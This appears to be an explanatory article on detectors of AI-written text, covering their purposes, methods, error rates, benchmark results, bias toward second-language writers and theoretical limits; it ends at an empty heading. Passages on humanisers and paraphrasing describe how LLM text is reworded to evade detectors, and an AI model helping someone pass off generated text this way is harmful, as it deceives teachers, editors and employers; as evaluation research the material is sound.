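# Detectors of AI-written text as a defence against misuse: why they are proposed and where they help

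## What detectors are and what misuse they are meant to counter

A detector of AI-written text is software that estimates how likely it is that a text came from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The detector gives the text a score and, if the score passes a set threshold, flags the text as LLM-generated, meaning that an LLM chose most of the wording, whatever prompt the person supplied. Teachers, journal editors, publishers, recruiters and people who run spam filters have reason to want detectors because they treat writing as evidence of other things, such as that a student understood a book, a reviewer read a paper, a reporter phoned sources or a bank sent a message.

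### Why readers trusted writing

Writing could serve as that sign because it took effort. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea from Michael Spence's work in 1973. A signal is informative when people who have the quality in question can produce it more easily than people who lack it. A good programmer who has understood a job advert can write a specific, sensible application without much trouble, while a weak one has to struggle and mostly doesn't bother. Specific applications therefore tend to come from good programmers, and an employer can learn something from them even without caring about prose. An LLM can write a specific application in seconds for either programmer.

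In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied how LLMs changed hiring on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small coding jobs and workers apply with a short proposal and a price. They scored how closely each proposal fitted the job and used click records to see how long the worker had spent on the proposal. Before LLMs spread, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it went with effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring dropped sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting a finished job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. Galdin and Silbert also simulated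 a market in which proposals carry no information, and there employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

That simulation is the extreme case. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied how employers on the same site actually behaved after April 2023, when the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes the cover letter. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the button. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers could not tell who had, so workers who still wrote every letter themselves also lost credit for it. The basic argument for detection is that if readers could tell the two kinds of letter apart, a letter written without AI would be worth something again.

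Readers can use signals other than writing. The employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages over the months they studied. But newcomers don't have a reputation score. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, expect something similar in science, where editors who can no longer judge a paper by its writing may rely on the author's university. In their data on preprints, papers posted before peer review, more complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication if the paper showed no sign of LLM help, and a worse chance if it did. They sorted the papers with a word-frequency detector run on abstracts, which they admit is imperfect, and they do not claim to have shown cause and effect.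 Not everyone has adjusted as quickly as the employers. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the widespread use of generative AI.

### Four harms

Several different complaints hide under the word "misuse", and a detector suits some of them much better than others.

The misuse most people think of is false credit, where a student gets a mark, or an author a publication, for something an LLM wrote. When a student does this, it harms honest classmates and anyone who later relies on the degree.

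Another misuse shifts work onto readers. Writing a page used to take longer than reading it, which kept the effort on the two sides roughly balanced. Now a reviewer can feed a manuscript to a chatbot and send back the output unread, and the manuscript's authors must spend days answering objections that nobody held. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists such reviews among the reasons for building a detector. Disclosing that a chatbot wrote the text doesn't remove this harm, because readers still have to deal with text that nobody thought about.

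Deception about who is speaking includes phishing messages that imitate a bank, product reviews from invented customers, and chatbots that pose as people. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), which announced a detector, lists chatbots posing as people among the reasons for the detector, along with automated misinformation campaigns and academic dishonesty.

A large volume of text does damage even when each text is harmless, because someone has to sort through it. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in job applications over one year, according to press coverage that Cui and colleagues cite, and generative AI is widely thought to be a main cause. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who started using LLMs then posted between 36% and 60% more preprints than similar researchers who hadn't, depending on the repository.

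A detector estimates where a text's wording came from. In a case of false credit, that is very nearly the question at issue, but in the other cases it is only a stand-in for whether the text does harm. A phishing message is just as harmful when a person wrote it, and an accurate news report drafted by an LLM does not misinform its readers. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) made this distinction in *GLTR*, an early detection tool, which looks for a text's statistical signature and does not assess its content. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, go further and would rather put effort into checking content, such as facts, than into judging style. That is good advice for a news desk, but it helps a teacher less, because every fact in a class's essays may be right.

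### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind works from perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text's wording is. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The detector runs the text through a model of its own and notes the probability of each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

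If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. LLMs mostly pick likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, while people use less likely ones more often. The weakness is that some human writing is also predictable. OpenAI's example is a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever wrote it. Newer methods try to allow for this. Fast-DetectGPT, as Zhou and colleagues explain it, adds up the log-probabilities of the words in the text, subtracts the total expected if a model had chosen the word at each position, and divides by the standard deviation. A high result means that the words are likely even for that particular passage.

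Some detectors are classifiers that learn from many labelled examples of human and machine text, without relying on a theory of how the two differ. OpenAI trained its classifier on pairs of texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by a model. Zhou and colleagues took human texts from 18 datasets in eight fields, including medicine and legislation. They used only datasets from before November 2022 because later ones might contain ChatGPT's output. They covered a range of fields because a classifier trained mostly on one field does well there and badly elsewhere. A classifier can also be highly confident in a wrong answer when a text is quite unlike its training data, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own.

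A watermark check needs the cooperation of the LLM's provider. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a scheme in which the provider makes the model favour words on a "green list". Anyone with the secret key can then test whether a text contains more of those words than chance would produce. This statistical test has a known probability of error, but it can only identify text from providers that take part, and paraphrasing can remove the pattern.

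### Thresholds and errors

Each of these methods gives a text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the detector flags it. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of LLM-generated texts that it fails to flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, so no change of threshold can lower both for a given detector. Geng and Poibeau point out that 85% accuracy means 15% errors, in any mixture of false positives and false negatives, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake a detector tends to make.

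Zhou and colleagues let users of their website set the false positive rate, which is 5% by default. If a school runs the detector at that setting on 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves, it will flag about 50 of them, all wrongly. To estimate what share of its flags are wrong, a school also needs the base rate, which is the share of all the checked texts that are LLM-generated. A detector's error rates don't include this number, and a school usually has to guess it.

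### What counts as LLM-generated

Many texts fit neither of the categories used so far, human-written and machine-written. For example, someone might draft a report, have an LLM fix the grammar, accept half the changes, ask for a smoother opening and then rewrite the end. Text that a person wrote and an LLM then corrected, reworded or extended is usually called LLM-assisted text.

Geng and Poibeau found no agreed definition of LLM-generated text. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey of the field, includes anything that a machine has produced, modified or extended, which would cover a letter that a person wrote and a machine spell-checked. Another survey counts the output of any text-generating system built on a neural language model. A third also requires the content to be cohesive, grammatical and pertinent. Geng and Poibeau argue that, in practice, detectors target the text that LLMs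 return in response to the most common and direct prompts, which is a narrower category than any of these definitions.

One experiment tested how much the prompt affects a detector's score. Five LLMs polished or rewrote the opening paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, with and without the word "please" in the prompt, and Fast-DetectGPT scored the original and every new version. In one of the two set-ups, the detector rated Turing's own paragraph 33% likely to be machine-generated. It gave GPT-3.5's polished version 27%, and the version GPT-3.5 produced after a polite request 79%. All four of GPT-4o's versions scored as more human than Turing's original. The experiment can't provide an error rate, because it used one detector from 2023 and one paragraph, which is so famous that it is probably in most models' training data. But it does show that a detector's score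 can be a poor guide to what an LLM did to a text.

Detection works better when an LLM writes the whole text than when it edits a human's. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compared about 45,000 human and LLM-generated texts, from eight LLMs and five kinds of writing, on 14 simple features such as sentence length and punctuation. Two features distinguished the generated texts across almost all models and kinds of writing: a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy, meaning that the words are more evenly spread. A simple classifier using the 14 features was right more than 90% of the time for seven of the eight models, and about 79% for GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers then had LLMs edit 1,000 human texts with 31 different prompts. Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered entropy, so edited text was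 not just a weaker version of generated text. The features could still separate edited text from generated text, but they were much worse at separating it from unedited human writing.

Some developers have responded by moving beyond a two-way verdict of human or AI. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for scientific papers, has a version that labels text as human-written, AI-polished or AI-generated, because its two-way version could not separate polished from generated text and many institutions allow polishing. *MixDetect* (2026) aims to measure, word by word, how much of the wording an LLM changed. If a university permits grammar help but forbids LLM drafting, a two-way detector with the same weakness will lead it to accuse some students of drafting with an LLM when they only used the permitted help.

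LLM-assisted writing is now common in at least some fields. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 words that became suspiciously popular after ChatGPT appeared, including "delves" and "these". They projected each word's earlier trend forward and measured how far actual use exceeded it. In December 2025, half of all abstracts in their collection contained "these", compared with a projected third. Combining many such words, they estimate that 89% of papers published that month had LLM-assisted wording somewhere in the main text. This estimate assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, which becomes less certain each year as people pick up the style of LLMs. The method also estimates the share only for a whole collection and cannot show whether a particular paper was LLM-assisted.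 Even if the true share is much lower, a label for any LLM involvement would now apply to most new biomedical papers.

### From propaganda to homework

Detectors of AI-written text were first developed for reasons that had little to do with students. The scores that follow are for models and detectors that have since been replaced, so they are not a reliable guide to products on sale in 2026.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any opening with paragraphs of plausible prose, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing among the feared uses. The company released increasingly large versions over nine months so that others could study the risk at each step. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers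 found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. It estimated that a detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time in real use, while existing detectors reached the low to mid 90s. In November it released the full model with a classifier that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text. OpenAI did not think the classifier was good enough to use alone, and wanted it combined with human judgment and information about where a text came from. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then.

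In May 2019, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues published *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, which introduced Grover, a model that could generate propaganda. Given a headline, such as one linking vaccines to autism, Grover writes a whole news article. The paper treats the problem as a game between an adversary who writes fake stories and a verifier who has plenty of real news but few examples of the adversary's work. Paid raters judged Grover's articles worse than real journalism, but when Grover rewrote articles from known propaganda sites, their trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. The best detectors built on other models distinguished Grover's articles from human ones with 73% accuracy, while a detector built on Grover itself reached 92%. Zellers and colleagues drew the awkward conclusion that researchers should release generators, because defenders need access to them.

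GLTR (June 2019) helps readers judge for themselves whether a text was machine-generated. It colours each word by its rank in a language model's list of likely next words: green for the top ten, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand and purple for the rest. Generated text is mostly green and yellow, while human text has red and purple words scattered through it. Gehrmann and colleagues tested GLTR on 35 students in a university course on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours and then five with them, with a 90-second limit. Accuracy rose from 54%, close to chance, to 72%. Practice may explain some of the gain, since the coloured round always came second, after a short tutorial. The low unaided score is better supported, as *Machine Generated Text* reports that untrained readers did no better than chance on the output of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

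ChatGPT came out in November 2022, free and easy to use, and within weeks concern shifted to the classroom. Edward Tian, an undergraduate at Princeton, put a detector called GPTZero online in early January 2023. It scored essays on perplexity and "burstiness", the variation from one sentence to the next, which tends to be greater in human prose. People used it 30,000 times in the first week, and it crashed. That autumn GPTZero replaced both measures with a trained classifier, and in October it signed a partnership with the American Federation of Teachers.

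OpenAI released its own classifier at the end of January 2023. In a test on English texts, it caught 26% of those written by LLMs and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by humans, even though OpenAI had set the threshold to keep false positives low. In a class where an LLM wrote one essay in ten, a classifier with those rates would correctly flag about three essays per hundred and wrongly flag about eight. OpenAI warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and should not be the main basis for a decision. It said it was releasing the classifier partly to learn whether such imperfect tools were useful. It withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

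## How accurate detectors are and how to test one

The classifier that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 is a poor guide to the detectors on sale today. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best commercial products flagged almost no human writing and caught nearly everything that an LLM wrote from a simple prompt. They did worse on some very short texts, on languages other than English and on text that imitated a particular author. Many free research detectors still perform poorly on ordinary prose. Anyone choosing a detector therefore needs test results for the kinds of text they plan to check, and may have to run the tests themselves.

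### Setting up a test

A tester needs texts that are known to be human-written, so most researchers use writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The machine texts should come from models that people use now. Both sets should match the genre and length of the texts the detector will be used on. The tester should also fix the threshold before seeing any scores, since it is easy to pick one afterwards that makes the detector look good.

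A detector's accuracy depends heavily on whether the test texts resemble the ones it was trained on. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, trained classifiers in two ways on one collection of human and LLM-generated text. The standard way trains a classifier to predict each text's label, and the alternative trains it to score machine texts above human ones. On student essays from the same collection, the standard classifier did slightly better, so a school that saw only those results would have chosen it. Thorat and Caines then simulated real use by testing both on student essays from elsewhere. Even at its best, the standard classifier wrongly flagged 91% of the human-written essays. The alternative flagged only 0.7% of them and still caught 84% of the LLM-generated essays.

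Genre can change the ranking too. In *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 14 openly available detectors on 32,000 texts, half by people and half by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The Rank method, which uses the same word ranks that GLTR shows in colour, scored 0.88 on abstracts of scientific papers and 0.51 on Yelp reviews. The best detector overall, DetectGPT, reached only 0.74. Most of these methods took their word probabilities from GPT-Neo, a small model from 2021, so using a newer model might improve their scores. The study tested no commercial products.

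Old human texts also pose a problem because they tend to mention old dates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used general-purpose LLMs as detectors and had them explain their verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned that a text must be human because it mentioned a year before 2022. When it used that argument on texts that an LLM had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy about who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%. To measure the overall effect, the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents. Three of the leading models changed at most four verdicts each, no more than they did between two runs on the same text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, changed 30 of its verdicts on who had thought of the ideas. Anyone with a few hundred old essays can repeat this check.

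A test should also use documents in the form the detector will receive them, including any material besides ordinary prose. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that the published documentation for Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, puts AI translations and reference lists outside the product's scope and warns of errors when software extracts text from PDFs. A journal that plans to upload whole PDFs should therefore test the detector on whole PDFs, because results from clean paragraphs may not apply to them.

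### What zero errors can show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages that people wrote before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written. Their false positive rates could still be above zero, because a detector that rarely errs can make no mistakes on 495 passages by chance.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of no false flags in n independent texts is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

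$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 495 passages the limit is 3/495, or about 0.6%. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays a year might therefore get between 0 and about 60 false flags from a detector that made none on this test. The share of all its flags that are correct also depends on the base rate.

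Even the 0.6% limit is somewhat too low, because it counts every passage as an independent trial. Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors, and a detector that misjudges one passage by an author may well misjudge the others. If it always did, the test would amount to 99 independent trials, and the limit would be 3%. The correct limit is probably between 0.6% and 3%.

Many encouraging results come from smaller samples. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and found no errors, but the true error rate on human texts could still be as high as 1.5%. Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, cites a study that found no errors in 160 genuine student assignments, where the rate could be as high as 1.9%. A tester would need about 3,000 human texts without an error to support a claim of one false flag per thousand texts.

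Tests of that size now exist for Pangram. Desai and colleagues ran version 4.1 on 9,687 English texts written by people and it flagged none, which puts the upper limit on its false positive rate at about 0.03%. One of the twelve authors works for Pangram, and the team excluded texts it doubted were written by people, as well as all texts in other languages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on less carefully selected text. The detector flagged two of 20,100 web pages drawn at random from a control period used to measure false positives. Pangram seems to flag ordinary human text very rarely, but neither test provides much evidence about translated text or text by people who learned to write from chatbots.

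### Deciding on the error rate first

The most detailed independent comparison of detectors is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025). They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 passages from résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote another on the same topic and of about the same length. Jabarian and Imas then tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free RoBERTa-based classifier trained on GPT-2 output.

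These detectors are hard to compare fairly because a score of 0.7 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages, even though it scored nearly all of them higher than the human passages in the same genre. For novel excerpts, the threshold that best separated the two was 0.003, so 0.5 was far too high.

Jabarian and Imas propose what they call a policy cap. The user decides what false positive rate is tolerable, and the tester adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that rate on a set of human texts. The tester then compares how much machine text each detector misses. A school might tolerate one false flag in 200 human texts, while someone clearing out spam might accept one in 20.

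| Detector | Human text flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Machine text missed, cap of 0.5% | Machine text missed, cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 100% | 0.2–3% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

The ranges cover the four LLMs. GPTZero's figure is 100% because it could meet the 0.5% cap on false positives only by flagging nothing. Its false positive rate stayed at 0.7%, about 14 of 1,992 passages, whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, which suggests that it gave those passages scores close to the maximum. With a slightly looser cap, it was one of the better detectors. A buyer who required 0.5% would therefore have rejected GPTZero over a difference of four passages.

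The paper has too few passages to test its strictest cap on false flags, 0.01%, because one false flag among 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%. Three of the four detectors had that rate at the 0.01% setting. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same passages that they used to count errors, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is. They did the same in a separate comparison that gave each detector its best threshold for each genre. Pangram's best thresholds ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novel excerpts, and a user with new texts could not have guessed them. The results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 are a safer guide. At that threshold, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of each LLM's text.

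Short texts are harder to classify. About 8% of the corpus consisted of passages under 50 words, such as brief reviews. On these, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of Amazon reviews and 2.5% of restaurant reviews, and GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of each. Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. Pangram usually missed less than 7% of the machine text, but it missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, and GPTZero missed 44%. Those last two figures are unreliable because they probably come from only nine passages, of which Pangram missed two. I infer this from the miss rates for short news, which are all multiples of one ninth.

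Jabarian and Imas also put every machine passage through a humaniser, a tool sold to reword LLM-generated text so that detectors miss it. Depending on the genre and the LLM, Pangram then missed between 0% and 5%, Originality.ai between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. GPTZero had caught nearly all the same passages before the rewording. The test used only one humaniser, in 2025, and its makers and the detector companies have had time to adapt to each other since. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that commercial detectors failed to catch humanised text in a test on abstracts of published papers, so Pangram's good result may not hold for every tool or genre. Jabarian and Imas expect their figures to become outdated, and they recommend regular public audits, like the stress tests regulators impose on banks.

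### When an LLM imitates an author

Epoch AI's more recent test included machine text that imitates a particular author's style, which Jabarian and Imas did not test. Its passages are about 500 words long and come equally from blogs, short fiction and scientific papers. For each of the 99 human authors, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote two pieces on the same subject. One answered a prompt of a few words, such as a request for a story about a lost dog, and the other imitated the author's style. This produced 297 machine passages of each kind. Epoch AI removed titles and headings so that detectors could not rely on formatting, and used each product's verdict at its default setting, which is what most users see.

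| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Simple prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (under 1%) |
| Imitation, missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitation of scientific prose only, missed | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

All three detectors are almost perfect on plainly prompted text, with almost identical results. They all do worse on imitations, mostly in scientific writing, and their results differ a little more. Pangram missed 1% of the imitated fiction but a quarter of the imitated science, including 16 of the 33 scientific passages by Gemini. With only 33 passages, that last miss rate could easily be off by ten or fifteen percentage points, but GPTZero also did worst on Gemini's science, missing 12 of the 33.

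A detector's miss rate depends partly on how testers count a verdict of partly AI. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. Epoch AI counted that as a miss, because an LLM had written the whole passage. If it counted as a catch, Pangram's miss rate on imitations would fall from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. Neither detector labelled any of the 495 human passages mixed. An editor who follows up on mixed verdicts would catch more AI text, but would also have to deal with every mixed verdict on a text that someone honestly wrote with a little AI help.

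Originality.ai's false flags in Epoch AI's test are a good reason to test a detector on the genre it will check. Sixteen of the 19 were on fiction, where it wrongly flagged about one passage in ten. In Jabarian and Imas's test, the same company's detector wrongly flagged only 0.25% of novel excerpts, even at the very low threshold of 0.003. Those excerpts came from novels published before 2000, many of them old enough to be out of copyright, whereas Epoch AI used short stories by modern writers. The product may also have changed between the two tests.

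A clean result therefore deserves less trust than a flag, especially for a scientific paper. When the best products flag an ordinary English text of a few hundred words, the text is now seldom one that a person wrote alone. But someone who tries to avoid detection has a fair chance of succeeding.

### Chatbots as detectors, and edited text

Many people check a suspicious text by asking a chatbot whether AI wrote it, a method that was unreliable until recently. Desai and colleagues gave 72 LLMs, released between July 2024 and November 2026, the same instructions and the same sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. On the larger collection of 36,427 documents, Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, and Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687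 trusted human texts. Chatbots can also be cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram at its standard price.

The choice of model still matters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled the prose of about 14% of the fully human documents in the sample as AI-written. Recent news is harder to classify, even for the good models. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 articles that were published after the model's release and that Pangram classified as human. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

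Detectors are still less accurate on edited text. Fable 5.2's accuracy fell to 81% on texts where a person had the ideas and an LLM wrote, rewrote or polished the prose. That figure is hard to interpret, because Desai and colleagues counted a text as AI prose however lightly the LLM had edited it, and in one set of documents the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram's makers call a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing, so the researchers left Pangram out of this part of the comparison. The right definition depends on the rule that a school or journal wants to enforce.

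Turnitin, which many universities use, also has trouble with text that mixes human and AI writing. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a study in which Lucky Atamhenwan submitted 81 sample essays with differing amounts of AI text. The results suggest that such tools may overstate light use of an LLM and understate heavy use. If so, a student who used an LLM to fix some grammar could get into more trouble over the detector's percentage score than one who generated half the essay. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also concludes that commercial detectors penalise acceptable AI editing. A university testing a detector should therefore include essays with the kinds of help that its rules allow, as well as the purely human and purely machine texts that most published tests use.

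Detectors also catch less AI-written text in other languages than in English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the machine-written texts in a non-English set, and an open detector caught 36%. Both figures are far below commercial products' rates in English, so a school in Madrid or Seoul can't rely on results from English tests.

### People who write in a second language

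The best-known criticism of detectors is that they discriminate against non-native English speakers. It rests mainly on a study by Liang and colleagues (2023), who ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for such speakers. As Do recounts, the detectors flagged an average of 61% of these essays as AI-written, and they were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. The sample is small, but a 61% error rate is much too high to be due to chance.

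The bias against second-language writers may plausibly come from detectors that treat low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. People writing carefully in a second language tend to use common words and familiar sentence patterns, which lowers the perplexity of their text. A classifier that learns from examples doesn't necessarily share this bias, though it can pick it up if its human examples include few second-language writers.

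Later evidence from a commercial product is more reassuring. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the first three of the six admissions cycles, before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged almost nobody. The researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had submitted English test scores. Unlike most tests, the study used real essays with real consequences. However, applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates. The researchers also counted only high-confidence flags, so someone who acts on weaker ones could see more errors.

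In *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), however, 13 open detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The paper used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, obtained from an English editing company in original and professionally edited versions. These rates are for the originals from 2018 to 2022. Four detectors that rely on simple word probabilities flagged almost every manuscript. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, an older RoBERTa classifier 93%, and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, almost none.

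A human editor changes a manuscript's style but not its author or content, so a detector that responded only to a text's origin would give the edited and unedited versions much the same score. Instead, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. Scores tended to change more in manuscripts that were edited more heavily. These detectors evidently respond to style, and they differ in which styles they score as machine-written.

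Park and colleagues had no matching manuscripts by native speakers, so they can't say how much of the error comes from writing in a second language. A rate near 100% probably means that the standard threshold was badly wrong for academic prose, and a new threshold might make some of those detectors usable. One of the study's authors works for the editing company. Binoculars' low false positive rate doesn't make it a good choice, because a detector can avoid false flags by flagging very little. In Zhao and colleagues' test with newer LLMs, its AUC was 0.59, not much better than guessing.

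So the finding from 2023 still applies to some detectors but does not seem to apply to at least one popular product. An institution with many international students can easily test its own detector by running it on essays those students wrote before ChatGPT was released. People who write in their own language and translate with an LLM remain at risk even if the detector is accurate. The detector may be right that an LLM chose the English words, but a reader who concludes that the LLM did the work may be quite wrong.

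### Whether better LLMs will defeat detection

Some researchers argue that detection must eventually fail, however good detectors become. The best-known version of this argument is a theorem in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023). It uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of possible texts, there is some chance that a human text falls in the set and some chance that a machine text does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all sets. It is 0 if people and the LLM are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if they never write the same text.

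A detector at a given threshold is just such a collection, namely all the texts that it would flag. The share of machine texts that it catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.5, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of machine texts. Plotting the highest possible catch rate against every false positive rate from 0 to 1, and measuring the area under that line, gives a ceiling on the AUC:

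$$\text{AUC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + TV,\, 1)\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

The ceiling applies to every detector, however well designed. It is 0.875 when TV is 0.5, and falls to 0.5, the same as guessing, when TV is 0. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV will shrink as LLMs get better at writing like people, lowering the ceiling.

The theorem is mathematically sound, but it doesn't specify how large TV is. Measured results give a lower bound, because a detector can have a high AUC only if TV is large. Pangram's lowest AUC in Jabarian and Imas's main test was 0.998, which requires a TV of at least about 0.93 on those texts. Imitating human prose lowers TV, or at least makes the difference harder for detectors to exploit. Pangram caught about 75% of Epoch AI's imitations of scientific prose and flagged none of the human scientific passages, so TV there was probably at least around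 0.75. LLMs write far better in 2026 than they did in 2023, but their ordinary output is still easy to tell from human prose. Fluent writing is evidently not the same as human-like writing, and companies train their models mainly for fluency.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reply to the theorem directly in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They point out that a detector often has more than one sample to judge, and that small differences add up. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time looks fair after one toss and clearly biased after a few thousand. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, a standard inequality gives the distance for n of them together:

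$$TV_n \ge 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\,TV^2}{2}\right)$$

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and LLM text is only 0.1 for a single sample, the AUC can be at most about 0.6. With 600 samples, the combined TV is at least 0.9, and the limit on the AUC rises to at least 0.995. As long as human and LLM writing differ at all, the difference can be detected with enough text. Longer texts help for the same reason, though usually by less than the formula implies, because the sentences in an essay are not independent of each other.

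The reply is most useful to someone who can collect a lot of text from one source, such as a platform looking at hundreds of reviews from one account. It is less useful to a teacher with a single 500-word essay. Pooling several essays by the same student breaks the assumption that all the samples have the same origin if the student used an LLM for one essay in five.

People trying to evade detection can also keep changing the text that detectors face. Thorat and Caines accept this and compare detection to the contest between social media companies and bots, in which defenders keep retraining their tools and never win permanently. *Beyond Detection* (2026) says that evasion can make a text nearly undetectable to software, but it also cites research in which people who regularly write with LLMs still recognised AI-written text after it had been paraphrased and humanised. The theorem applies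 to human readers as much as to programs, so if those readers can still tell the difference, TV is still well above zero for that text, and the detectors that miss it could be improved.

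## What a flag proves and how to act on it

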